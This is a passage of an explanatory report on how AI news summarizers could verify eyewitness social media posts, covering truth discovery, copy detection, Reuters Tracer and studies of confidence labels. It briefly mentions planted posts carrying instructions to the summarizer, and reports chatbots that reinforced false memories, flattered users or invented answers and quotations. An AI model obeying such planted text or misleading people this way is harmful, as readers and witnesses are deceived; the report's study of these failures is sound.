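1. An alert from the US Geological Survey about an earthquake triggered a search for related tweets.
2. A classifier discarded tweets that weren't about the earthquake.
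3. A second classifier picked out likely witnesses from their wording, emotional tone and profile data. On tweets that it classified with high confidence, it scored 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall.
4. Bots sent a question to each selected user. They asked people whose tweets had a location tag about damage, and could ask the others where they were.
5. Software extracted place names and reports of damage from the replies.

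HERMES monitored up to 436 earthquakes between February and May. It received 132 to 164 replies for each of the five earthquakes that drew the most. The average delay ranged from 5 to 28 minutes, and 78 to 96 percent of the replies contained useful information. The researchers compared the number of replies with the number of relevant tweets, not the number of questions, so these figures don't give a response rate.

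Asking the poster one question could be enough to correct the classifier. HERMES selected one user as a likely witness to an earthquake after she tweeted to ask who had felt it. When asked, she said that people could not feel it where she was, though others nearby had.

HERMES received its most misleading replies after the worst of the five disasters, the magnitude 7.5 earthquake in Nepal. It found 8,545 relevant tweets but received only 160 replies, mainly because Twitter limited how many questions the bots could send. Most replies came from people in surrounding countries, who had felt the shaking but seen no damage. Fewer than 2 percent of the replies to questions about damage reported any, compared with 9 percent of unprompted tweets, so a summarizer that relied only on the replies would have badly understated the disaster. Avvenuti and colleagues suggest that people in the devastated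 area may have been unable to communicate, and that the unprompted reports of damage may have been second-hand.

### Could an AI system conduct the interview?

HERMES never tested whether a reply was true. A language model could ask follow-up questions and compare the answers with a map, and it could do this with hundreds of people at once. Experiments suggest that it could at least collect a decent account. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) studied 90 mock witnesses. Ten minutes after the event, some answered questions from a chatbot, some answered questions from a person, and the rest gave no account. The chatbot group gave an average of 37 correct details and the group with a human interviewer gave 39.5, a difference small enough to be chance. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group recalled 57 correct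 details, the group with a human interviewer 52, and the group that had given no early account 38. But all the participants had witnessed the mock event, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot would notice someone who hadn't.

To catch an impostor, an interviewer has to follow up on odd answers. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT or untrained people question 78 children about a video. ChatGPT's questions drew out as much correct information and less false information overall, but the human interviewers followed up more on the children's answers. Better instructions might get ChatGPT to follow up more. *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* describes another AI interviewer, built to ask people about their experience with software, that often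 asked follow-up questions.

A careless interviewer can also damage the evidence. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched security footage of a robbery. Most then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One question mentioned the robbers' car, although they had arrived on foot. The researchers had told one chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. People who talked to it formed false memories on 36.4 percent of the misleading points, compared with 21.6 percent for a written survey and 10.8 percent for people who were asked no misleading questions. The chatbot's figure was almost the same a week later. That chatbot was a deliberately bad interviewer, but a summarizer that has already drafted "gunman in a black car" could easily ask a witness about the black car.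 It should first ask witnesses to describe what happened in their own words, and its questions should not include details from its draft.

The software also needs to keep the witness's exact words. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared ten interviews by a language model with six by clinicians. Both the model and the clinicians recorded answers on topics that nobody had raised, but the model did so 2.5 times as often per session. In a breaking story, such an invented answer would look like a direct quotation from the scene.

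The operator should identify itself in the first message and explain that an AI system is asking and that the answers may appear in a public summary. The person should be able to refuse without getting another message. The summarizer should ask separately for consent to quote them, name them or use their video. HERMES contacted nobody more than once, but if ten companies followed the same rule, a witness could still get ten messages. A summarizer that wrote to every account in the worked example would also bother up to 4,985 people who weren't there. First Draft advises reaching out only when it is possible and safe, and an editor should decide whether to message someone who may be hiding or injured.

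### When software writes the testimony

Language models can now produce every verbal clue that the old classifiers counted. A hoaxer can ask one for twenty posts from people fleeing a shopping center, each with "I", a street name, "just now" and a few typing errors. A classifier that relied on those clues might well rank the fakes above a post from a real witness who typed only "what was that".

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants, who could not reliably distinguish news text written by six language models from news text written by people. This was true even for small open models that anyone can download. Posts are shorter than news articles, so they probably give readers even fewer clues.

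A change of style gave the Reddit hoaxer away. Newton and several Reddit users noticed that his messages contained mistakes that the original post didn't. But the hoaxer could have used a model to write the messages too, and an honest witness may use one to translate a post or correct its spelling. So a mismatch is a good reason to ask another question, but it doesn't prove the story is false.

Detail is also weaker evidence than it used to be. Newton writes that for most of his career, an 18-page technical document would have seemed credible largely because it would have taken so long to make. A hoaxer can now produce one in minutes, and can paste an interviewer's questions into a chatbot that can describe the local streets. If an AI interviewer accepts typed answers about a fire, those answers could come from another AI system, and neither system would have any evidence of the fire.

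Verifiers can still ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as the original file, the frames before and after the published clip, and an account history that began long before the event. A new photo of the scene from a different angle would be strong evidence that the poster was there, but asking for one could send a witness back toward the danger, so software shouldn't make that request without an editor's approval.

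## When do many posts amount to confirmation?

Even a genuine witness can be mistaken, so journalists look for a second one. Reuters' *Standards & Values* prefers two or more sources to one, requires special authorization for a story from a single anonymous source, and forbids writing "sources" when there is only one. In *When is it ok to use anonymous sources*, the Associated Press (AP) routinely requires more than one independent source for anonymous material, along with a manager's approval. It also bans quoting social media posts when the author's real identity is unknown, which would exclude many of the posts a live summarizer depends on.

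Whether many posts amount to confirmation depends largely on whether their sources are independent. Two sources are independent if neither got the information from the other and they didn't both get it from the same third source. AP has applied this idea to video from the public. Poynter (2012) quotes a note to AP's clients that described one such video as "consistent with independent AP reporting" and warned that user-generated content "cannot be absolutely verified".

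A large number of posts can come from very few sources. *The Age of Social Sensing* (2018) treats social media users as sensors and points out where the comparison fails. A working thermometer measures only the air around it, while people constantly repeat what others have posted, especially if they trust the person who posted it.

### What a copy is worth

A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose a claim starts with a 10 percent chance of being true. Its odds are then 1 to 9: one chance that it's true against nine that it's false. Suppose also that a first-hand post is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true. Each independent post multiplies the odds by four, so three of them give:

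odds = (1 ÷ 9) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 9

probability = 64 ÷ (64 + 9) ≈ 88%

Now suppose two of the three posts are copies. Someone who reposts a claim without checking it would do so whether or not it was true, so each copy multiplies the odds by one. The odds stay at 4 to 9, a probability of 31 percent, however many copies appear.

| Number of posts | If all are independent | If all but one are copies |
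|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 9 (31%) | 4 to 9 (31%) |
| 2 | 16 to 9 (64%) | 4 to 9 (31%) |
| 3 | 64 to 9 (88%) | 4 to 9 (31%) |
| 5 | 1,024 to 9 (99%) | 4 to 9 (31%) |
| 1,000 | Practically certain | 4 to 9 (31%) |

The middle column overstates the evidence when witnesses could all make the same mistake independently, which is common. Ten people near a station may hear bangs and each write "shots" without having read anyone else's post. If the bangs were fireworks, all ten could be wrong. Their posts are good evidence of loud bangs but much weaker evidence of a gun. A post from someone who saw the gun, or a call to the hospital, would add more than an eleventh post from someone who heard the noise.

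Missing posts are evidence too. Suppose a single post reports an explosion at a busy station, and half an hour later nobody else there has mentioned it. If the chance of that silence is 10 percent when the claim is true and 80 percent when it's false, the silence divides the odds that the claim is true by eight. The odds fall from 4:9 to 4:72, a probability of about 5 percent. This reasoning would have counted heavily against Grok's report of a missile strike on Tel Aviv. It would be dangerous after an earthquake that had cut off the phone network, because the fewest posts might come from the worst-hit places.

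### How software looks for copies

Reposts are the easiest copies to find, because the platform records which post each one came from. Shared links are almost as useful for finding copies. If 200 posts cite the same article, they share one source, and the summarizer should check that article.

Timing helps show who copied whom. A post can't be a copy of one that appeared later, and several people who post within seconds of a bang have had little time to read each other's posts. Connections between accounts also matter. People exchange information far more within their own communities than across them, according to *The Age of Social Sensing*, so similar reports from two groups that rarely interact are more likely to be independent than similar reports from friends.

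Many people copy a text without using the repost button. Software can catch this by comparing short runs of words. Take these three made-up posts:

- A: "smoke coming from the hospital roof and they are moving patients out"
- B: "BREAKING smoke coming from the hospital roof, they are moving patients out"
- C: "nurses wheeling beds into the car park at the hospital, roof is on fire"

A and B each contain ten runs of three words and have seven in common. The two posts contain 13 different runs in total, so their overlap is seven divided by 13, or 54 percent. A and C share only "the hospital roof", an overlap of about 5 percent. A threshold of 30 percent would mark B as a probable copy but not C. For pictures, the perceptual hashes used to find old images can also identify probable copies.

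A paraphrase such as "patients being evacuated, there's smoke above the hospital" shares no three-word run with A, so this method would treat it as independent. A language model could detect that the two posts mean the same thing, but this wouldn't distinguish a copy from a confirmation, because two real witnesses to the same fire would also write posts with the same meaning. Shared odd details can reveal copying. If both posts misspell the hospital's name in the same way, or put the fire on a floor the building doesn't have, one author probably got the detail from the other.

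### Estimating truth and reliability together

Truth discovery methods estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the basic procedure. The software starts with a guess about how reliable each source is and uses those guesses to weigh the sources' claims. It picks the best-supported answer to each question, then raises its reliability estimates for the sources that gave those answers. It repeats these steps until the results settle.

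A minority answer can win when better sources get more weight. In the survey's example, three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two list Kenya for Barack Obama, and one lists Hawaii. Four of the other five politicians also have a majority answer. The source that lists Hawaii agrees with the majority on all four, while the other two sources agree on three and one. A method that gives enough extra weight to the best source picks Hawaii.

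The basic loop assumes that sources don't copy each other. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which some do. Five sources list where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about all five. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 added a mistake of its own.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 | Majority |
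|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft | Right |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wrong |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Right |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA | Wrong |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington | Wrong |

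Without the two copiers, a simple vote gets four of the five right and ties on Carey. With them, it gets three wrong.

Dong and colleagues break the tie by weighing each source by its accuracy. If *A* is the share of a source's answers that are true and *n* is the number of possible false answers, the weight is:

weight = *n* × *A* ÷ (1 − *A*)

This is the same kind of multiplier as the four in the odds example. For a yes-or-no question, *n* is 1, so a source that is right 80 percent of the time has a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. In the Carey example, Dong and colleagues assume five possible false answers and accuracies of 97, 60 and 40 percent for sources 1, 2 and 3. The weights are then about 162, 7.5 and 3.3, and UC Irvine is about 90 percent likely to be the correct answer.

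To deal with the copiers, the software also has to work out who copied. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes the earliest Bayesian method that does this, which Dong and others proposed in 2009. With the source accuracies that a later version added, it works roughly like this:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy.
2. For each question, treat the answer with the most votes as true for now.
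3. For each pair of sources, count how often they share a true answer, share a false answer, or disagree. Use these counts to estimate the chance that one copied from the other.
4. Recount the votes, with a smaller vote for any source that probably copied from one already counted.
5. Update each source's accuracy, and repeat from step 2 with the new weights until the answers stop changing.

Step 3 relies on a principle that *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) illustrates with students who copy on a multiple-choice quiz. Two good students will share many right answers without copying, but sharing the same wrong answers is suspicious. Suppose two sources are each right 80 percent of the time and each question has five possible wrong answers. If the sources are independent, they will give the same wrong answer 0.8 percent of the time. If one copies 80 percent of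 its answers from the other, that rises to about 16 percent. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying versus independence by about 20.

In the table, sources 1 and 2 share three answers, all true. Dong and colleagues calculate a 92 percent chance that the two sources are independent. The same formula gives about a 99.9 percent chance of copying between sources 3 and 4, which share three false answers.

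Step 4 then reduces the copies' votes. If copying is certain and a copier takes 80 percent of its answers from others, the original gets one vote, the first copy 0.2, the second 0.04, and so on. The original and a thousand copies count for only 1.25 votes. In the odds example, 1.25 votes would raise the probability from 31 percent to 39 percent, and more copies would not raise it further. The small increase allows for the chance that a copier also checked the claim.

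### Where truth discovery fails

The 99.9 percent figure depends on knowing which answers are false, and the software doesn't have that information at the start. If it starts with the majority's answers, it treats sources 1 and 2 as sharing two mistakes, about DeWitt and Halevy, because they disagree with the majority on both. With a starting accuracy of 80 percent for every source, the formula then gives a 95 percent chance of copying for sources 1 and 2, but only 71 percent for sources 3 and 4. The two sources that were right are therefore rated as more likely to have copied than the two that did. A version that treats the winner of each vote as settled never corrects this error, because the recount produces the same winners. Dong and colleagues keep a probability for each answer, which makes the error easier to correct, but a large enough wrong majority can still lead to the wrong result.

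Such majorities are likely in breaking news because most accounts that post about an event were not there. Dong and colleagues also limit their method mainly to "good" sources, which are more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. On a yes-or-no question, a good source is right more than half the time. Most accounts that repeat a popular rumor don't meet that standard.

The method has almost no data for judging a new account. Source 1 answered five questions, but a witness may post only once, from an account that has never mentioned news before. The software has to give that account a default accuracy, while a busy aggregator that copies from good newspapers builds up an excellent record. If the two disagree about what the witness saw, the software favors the aggregator, even though the witness knows more.

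Copying is also harder to spot in yes-or-no claims. Because there is only one possible wrong answer, two independent sources will often share it by chance. A shared mistake therefore makes copying only about four times as likely, compared with 20 times in the earlier calculation. Software has a better chance of detecting copying in claims that contain names, numbers and places than in a claim like "there's a second gunman".

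Finally, the basic method assumes that the truth doesn't change. A death toll of three may be correct at noon but wrong by one o'clock. Unless the software records when each post appeared, it will treat an accurate early report as a mistake and lower its estimate of how reliable the person who posted it is.

### Reuters Tracer

Reuters built a system that dealt with many of these problems before language models were good enough to write summaries. *Reuters Tracer* (Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2017) describes how the system processed more than 12 million tweets a day, about 2 percent of Twitter. It discarded spam and chatter, grouped similar tweets, and treated any new group of three as a possible event. It then chose one tweet from the group as the headline and scored the group on how likely it was to be true.

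Three similar tweets could be one tweet and two copies, so Tracer looked for their origin. It traced retweets to the original tweet, treated any web page that a tweet cited as the source, and searched Twitter for the earliest tweet about the event. If the source was a satirical site such as *The Onion*, Tracer would probably flag the story as false. As a group of tweets grew, Tracer also compared those that supported the claim with those that questioned or denied it, and favored the more credible side.

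Tracer reported a fire at O'Hare airport in October 2016 about 23 minutes before Reuters' first alert, and a nightclub shooting in Istanbul about three minutes before. Its accuracy is harder to judge. Among stories it rated newsworthy, 98 percent of those it scored as true when they had only three tweets were true. But 99 percent of all the sampled stories in that group were true, so the score did no better than assuming that every story was true. The score was more useful for stories of local interest, of which 91 percent were true overall, compared with 96 percent of those Tracer scored as true.

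Tracer did worse with falsehoods. When it flagged a three-tweet group as a rumor, it was right 63 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues also tested it on famous fake stories from the 2016 US election, and it flagged only 65 to 75 percent of the groups about them. Verified users had sometimes been fooled and helped spread the stories, and true and false election news sometimes ended up in the same group.

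Tracer also tended to favor polished retellings over the words of people at the scene, a bias that a modern summarizer could easily repeat. To get headlines that sounded like news, it penalized tweets with first-person pronouns, informal spelling and hashtags in the middle, which are features of many eyewitness posts.

Reuters journalists could see the truth score as a row of colored dots and decide what to pursue. The company also automatically sent financial clients about 101 disaster headlines a day that no person had checked. Liu and colleagues list filters for these headlines by topic, novelty, scale and location, but not by truth score.

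### Plausibility and harm

Two studies from 2026 use language models to judge qualities of posts that a count doesn't measure. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, published in May, used a model to compare posts about six earthquakes with PAGER, a US Geological Survey system that estimates shaking, deaths and economic losses. The researchers started with more than 200,000 posts, and their main results cover 28,681. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, rated the plausibility of each post's claim from 1 to 5 and gave a confidence score for that rating from 0 to 100. The researchers ran the model three times per post and averaged the results.

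They then divided the posts into four groups, from plausible with high confidence to implausible with low confidence, and had the model write a separate report on each. This was meant to let a responder act on the plausible, high-confidence posts and send someone to check plausible claims the model was unsure about.

The results show that the model used the scales, but not that it used them well. The researchers measured the spread of the plausibility ratings in bits, where 0 means that every post got the same rating and 2.32 means that all five ratings were equally common. The spread for the six earthquakes ranged from 0.89 to 1.82. Random ratings would have scored close to 2.32, so a wide spread doesn't show good judgment. Many confidence ratings were exactly 100, a common sign of overconfidence. Some reports differed clearly from a summary of all the posts, while others were nearly the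 same. Nobody checked which claims were true. A newer model might well give better ratings.

The study's most useful contribution is its comparison of posts with an independent source. Seismometer readings don't depend on what people post, so a shaking estimate that matches a post corroborates it, at least for the shaking.

*Beyond Truth Discovery* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) examines how much damage individual false claims could do. The researchers collected 911 Reddit posts about two 2024 hurricanes and the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, all labeled as false information in earlier datasets. An AI agent based on GPT-5.1 read the text, pictures, video and links in each post, searched the web, and extracted 1,471 separate false claims. Three people reviewed 600 of them and agreed that 98 to 99 percent were false.

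The same reviewers rated each of the 600 claims as easy or hard to believe, and as likely or unlikely to cause serious harm if believed. A claim that Hurricane Milton had flooded Disney World was believable but fairly harmless. A claim that hurricane survivors would have to repay $750 in federal aid was more dangerous, because it could stop people from applying. Yao and colleagues then tested how well models reproduced the reviewers' majority ratings:

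| Model | Believability | Harm | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, shown examples | 91% | 72% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B, shown examples | 72% | 76% | 54% |
| Four older text classifiers | 63–65% | 53–57% | 36–39% |

The reviewers' own disagreement makes GPT-5.1's weakness in judging harm less damning, since all three agreed on harm for only 76 to 82 percent of the claims. An editor still can't rely on the model to decide which false claims are dangerous.

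The high accuracy of the extraction step is weak evidence of how a live summarizer would perform. The posts were already labeled as false, and the agent searched the web long after the disasters, when it could find official corrections and published fact-checks. Nobody measured how many false claims it missed. The hurricane labels, from *MASH* (Yao, Murzakhmetov and colleagues, 2025), came mostly from another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and people decided the cases where its answers stayed inconsistent. That dataset leaves out X because access to X's data cost too much.

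A harm rating can set how much corroboration a claim needs. Suppose publishing a claim would do ten times as much harm if it were false as good if it were true. A summarizer should then require odds better than 10 to 1 that the claim is true. In the worked example, three independent posts give odds of 64 to 9, or about 7 to 1, which is not enough, but a fourth raises them to about 28 to 1.

### Do crowds correct themselves?

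Defenders of live summaries can argue that false claims attract corrections, so a system that reads everything will read the corrections too. Some evidence supports this. Liu and colleagues found that a few people often question or debunk a false rumor, and that Tracer's estimates improved as more tweets arrived. Zubiaga describes a 2017 competition on judging rumors in which the best system tallied whether people supported or denied each claim.

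Zubiaga cites a study in which ordinary users judged whether pieces of information were correct and tended to assume that most were. Tools that collect news from social media also favor popular stories, so a correction with few likes may never reach the text generator. Corrections often take hours to appear, while a summary may appear within minutes.

Posts that deny a report can also be wrong. After the missile strike on the school in Minab, many posts dismissed real footage as old, and a system that counted denials might have dropped a true report. A denial should face the same tests as the original claim, which are whether the person has a reason to know and whether they got the information from someone else. A reply that links to an earlier copy of the same video is far stronger evidence than many replies that only say "fake".

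Yao, Dasari and colleagues cite research finding that verified accounts played an important part in stopping false information during the 2012 hurricane season. At the time, Twitter gave blue check marks to accounts whose identity it had confirmed. Anyone can now buy one, so a summarizer should not treat it as a sign of reliability.

### Coordinated posting

People who copy a rumor usually leave traces because they aren't trying to hide the copying. A group that wants to deceive a summarizer can remove many of these traces by using a language model to word every post differently, spreading the posts over an hour, and posting from accounts that are years old. The posts will then pass a text comparison, and if they agree only on the false claim, copy detection will find few shared mistakes.

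Software can look for accounts that repeatedly appear together on unrelated topics, accounts created at about the same time, or a burst of supposed witnesses with no earlier connection to the area. None of these signs is proof, because members of a football club or a protest group also post together and may all have been at the event.

The possibility of such a campaign limits how much anonymous posts can prove, however many there are. Suppose that when a claim like this is false, there is a 2 percent chance that somebody fills the feed with convincing fake witnesses. The posts can be at most 50 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, because they appear 2 percent of the time even when it is false. If the odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 9, the posts can raise them to at most 50 to 9, or 85 percent, whether there are 20 posts or 20,000. To go beyond that, the summarizer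 needs evidence the group can't easily produce, such as a phone call to the hospital or a witness whom a journalist has interviewed.

Planting posts is easiest when few people are posting, as in the first minutes of an event or in a small town, because a handful of posts may be all the summarizer has. Some planted posts may also contain instructions for the software to include a claim or ignore other accounts. A summarizer should treat everything in a post as material to evaluate and never as an instruction. It is also safer to count independent sources in a separate program before the language model writes anything, so that nothing written in a post can change the count.

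### Officials and sensors

A sensor reading should count for more than posts on the question that the sensor measures. A seismometer can establish, independently of any rumor, that the ground shook, when, and roughly how strongly, but not that a particular building fell. PAGER's death figures are estimates from a model, not counts. After a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, a high-rise collapsed in Bangkok, far from the epicenter, while most of the city had little damage. The May 2026 study acknowledges that a system that relied on regional estimates might have rated true reports of the collapse as implausible. When a sensor reading conflicts with posts from several apparent witnesses about something the sensor doesn't measure directly, the summarizer should request a check rather than discard the posts.

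Official statements are strongest when they concern an official's own decisions. If the fire department's real account announces an evacuation order, the order exists, however many posts deny it. Officials may also have information that nobody else has, such as a count from several hospitals. The Associated Press's rules have long allowed for such cases. A version archived in 2009 accepts a single source in rare cases, when an authoritative figure gives information so detailed that there is "no question of its accuracy".

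On other matters, an official is a source like any other, though often a better one. An agency that is right 97 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions has a weight of about 32, which is between the weights of two independent posts (16) and three (64) in the worked example. The agency may also have got its information from the same emergency call or viral video as everybody else. John Daniszewski of AP writes that its journalists must check news releases and add information from other sources, and that the same principle applies to tweets. AP's tips, as listed by IJNet, a site for journalists, also include comparing material from the public with what officials have said.

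Officials can be badly wrong. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction the same way. Thousands of people posted the warning, but they all relied on one mistaken source. Officials may also have a reason to protect themselves. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, state officials first reported that a school police officer had confronted the gunman before he went in, then withdrew this two days after the shooting. By then, parents' videos from outside the school had raised serious doubts about how the police had responded, so a summarizer that always ranked the official account first would have favored the less reliable account.

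## How should a summary state doubt and correct mistakes?

After checking its sources, a summarizer may have one claim supported by a dozen witnesses and another from a single anonymous post. Readers can't tell which claim has more support unless the summary states the difference. Wording is therefore part of verification, as are deciding when to publish and handling mistakes afterward.

### How newsrooms mark status

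Newsrooms have no common scale, but their wording usually distinguishes three levels of support. A confirmed claim comes from an identified person in a position to know, or from evidence that reporters have checked themselves. A corroborated claim has at least two independent sources, though none is conclusive. AP's description of a video as "consistent with independent AP reporting" belongs at this level. An unconfirmed claim has one source, or several that may have copied each other.

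Reporters mostly indicate a claim's status by attributing it within the sentence. "Police say four people died" stays accurate if the police later revise the number, and readers know whose number it was. But attribution only helps if it names a source, and Grok often cites unnamed "reports".

Many newsrooms also publish lists of what is and isn't known during a big story. NPR has put a note on developing stories warning that some early media reports will turn out to be wrong. Saying explicitly that something is unknown, as in "police have not announced a cause", makes readers less likely to accept the most popular guess.

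### An explosion, rewritten

Suppose a live summarizer publishes this invented summary at 8:15 p.m.:

> A gas explosion at a warehouse in Eastport on Tuesday evening killed at least four people. Residents had complained of a strong smell of gas for days. Police are clearing nearby streets amid fears of a second blast.

The posts behind it support some of these claims much better than others:

| Claim | Evidence at 8:15 p.m. | Status |
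|---|---|---|
| A warehouse exploded | Six people in different streets posted about a bang within a minute of 7:42 p.m., and two videos from different angles show the same damaged building | Corroborated |
| Gas caused it | One resident guessed so, and 200 accounts repeated the guess | Unconfirmed |
| At least four people died | One account cites a friend at the hospital | Unconfirmed |
| The area had smelled of gas for days | The same resident posted this at 7:55 p.m. | Unconfirmed |
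| Police are clearing streets | The police department's account told people at 8:05 p.m. to leave two streets | Confirmed |
| People fear a second blast | Strangers speculated in replies to the police | No evidence of a danger |

A version that gives each claim its source, time and status could read:

> Corroborated: An explosion damaged a warehouse on Harbour Road in Eastport at about 7:42 p.m. on Tuesday, according to six people who posted from different streets and two videos that show the same building. Confirmed: At 8:05 p.m. police told people to leave Harbour Road and Mill Lane, without giving a reason. Unconfirmed: One resident posted at 7:55 p.m. that the street had smelled of gas for days, but as of 8:15 p.m. officials had not announced a cause or a casualty count.

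The new version is about twice as long and much less dramatic. It replaces "residents" with "one resident" and omits the second blast and the four deaths. "Unconfirmed reports of four deaths" would be accurate, but readers would still remember the number, and experiments suggest that the label "unconfirmed" would do little to weaken its effect.

### Do readers notice the labels?

Readers notice confidence labels, but the labels barely change their judgment. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Readers rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Their ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by about the same amount.

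One reason may be that people disagree about what "confidence" means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues heard it described as the chance that the answer is right, the share of the answer that is right, and the share that matches the cited source. One person took high confidence to mean that the system had double-checked. This supports stating the reason for doubt, as in "one resident posted", as well as a level of confidence. But nobody in this experiment rated news, so it doesn't show how well such wording would work in a live summary.

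A different drawback of color coding is that it can lower trust in the whole answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested AI search answers on 4,927 Americans. Some answers had uncertain passages in orange, and others also had confident passages in green. Both designs lowered trust, even though green was meant to reassure people, and readers spent less time on highlighted answers. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so they may still have trusted the green passages more than the orange ones.

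In the same experiment, links raised trust, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones. A summarizer could therefore make its mistakes more convincing if it attaches links without checking that they open and support the claim.

General warnings look weaker still. X puts its disclaimer that Grok can make mistakes on stories regardless of the evidence behind them. The closest large test is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which studied 2,610 people talking to a chatbot that flattered them. A banner that only disclosed the use of AI did not significantly change how people perceived the chatbot. Banners that described the flattery lowered trust slightly but did little to reduce the influence of the chatbot's advice.

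Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested wording closer to X's, a notice that information "may be inaccurate or incomplete". Its placement made no significant difference, and some people took the notice as a sign of honesty. This is weak evidence because only 52 people took part. The question about the disclaimer's influence also seems to have been a poor measure, since participants rated that influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for the most influential design.

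A general warning can also make people doubt what is true. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes an experiment by Clayton and others in which labels on specific headlines reduced belief in false news more than general warnings did. The general warnings also reduced belief in true news. Labels that only disclose AI authorship, which some laws require, have a similar problem, and they don't show readers which sentence to doubt. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested one on an article with a representative sample of British adults and found that it made the text seem less accurate.

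### When some claims have labels and others don't

Labeling only the doubtful claims can make the others look verified. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 1,568 Americans whether they would share various headlines. In one group, three-quarters of the false headlines carried a "FALSE" stamp.

| False headlines | Share that people would consider sharing |
|---|---|
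| In a group that saw no stamps | 29.8% |
| With a "FALSE" stamp | 16.1% |
| Without a stamp, shown alongside stamped ones | 36.2% |

The stamps still did more good than harm in this experiment. With three-quarters of the false headlines stamped, people would have shared about 21 percent of all false headlines, down from 29.8 percent. But if the effect on unstamped headlines stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would increase the sharing of false news. The effect would probably shrink as stamps became rarer, so the break-even point is likely lower than a third. In an earlier experiment with a subtler "disputed" tag, the same team found much smaller effects on whether people believed headlines.

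Labeling AI-generated pictures produces the same pattern. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users a mix of real and AI-generated pictures, with labels on half of the AI-generated ones. The labels made those pictures seem less authentic and the unlabeled pictures seem slightly more authentic, though the increase was only about a fifth the size of the decrease. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, also found that partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic.

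These experiments compared separate posts or headlines, but the same thing may happen among sentences in a single text. In a study of *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a tool that highlights faulty arguments on web pages, one participant said highlights might make people assume the rest of the text is fine.

Pennycook and colleagues found that the effect on unstamped false headlines disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when they also stamped most of the true headlines "TRUE". A live summarizer should therefore give every claim a status, as the Eastport rewrite does, instead of flagging only the weak ones.

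### What the EBU's criteria cover

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), written with the BBC, turns the errors from the EBU's study of news answers into a checklist. A good answer is accurate, gives context, separates opinion from fact and cites suitable sources. The toolkit also lists faults, including an overconfident tone.

The toolkit defines accuracy as both agreement with known facts and faithfulness to the source. In the first minutes of an event, usually only faithfulness can be checked. In one of the toolkit's examples, ChatGPT gave the number of bird flu cases in Britain as the number for "the UK and Europe". A summarizer of live posts could just as easily report the injuries on one street as the total for a city. In another example, ChatGPT changed Justin Trudeau's "It's a very stupid thing to do" into the quotation "stupid trade war". For posts, ordinary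 software can prevent altered quotations by comparing each one with the original text.

Perplexity treated missing information as a denial, an error that would be especially dangerous in a live summary. It found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. In Eastport, the same error would turn "officials have not announced a casualty count" into "nobody was hurt".

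The context criterion requires an answer to show how certain each statement is, which suits summaries of posts well. It also covers figures given without the right denominator. For example, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events, but only 29 of the 219 had enough data to judge. A summarizer makes a similar mistake when it reports what "most posts" claim without saying how few came from eyewitnesses.

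When summarizing eyewitness posts, a summarizer should separate what witnesses observed from what they inferred, as well as separating opinion from fact. If somebody posts "I heard shots", a summarizer should write that the person heard bangs and took them for gunfire.

The toolkit's assumption that published articles exist is clearest in its treatment of sourcing. It faults ChatGPT for citing a Reddit thread about why eastern Germans vote for the far-right AfD, because users wrote the thread, often anonymously, without editorial oversight. Nearly every source in a live summary would fail that test. The objection makes sense for a question that reporters and academics have studied for years, but a resident's post may be the best available evidence of what happened outside her window ten minutes ago. For posts, the first-hand test and a count of independent sources should replace the test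 of editorial control.

The other sourcing rules mostly fit. Readers must be able to open a cited post, and the post must contain the claim. The toolkit also faults Perplexity for crediting the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with reports that came almost entirely from news agencies, which is the same mistake as crediting a reposter with a witness's video.

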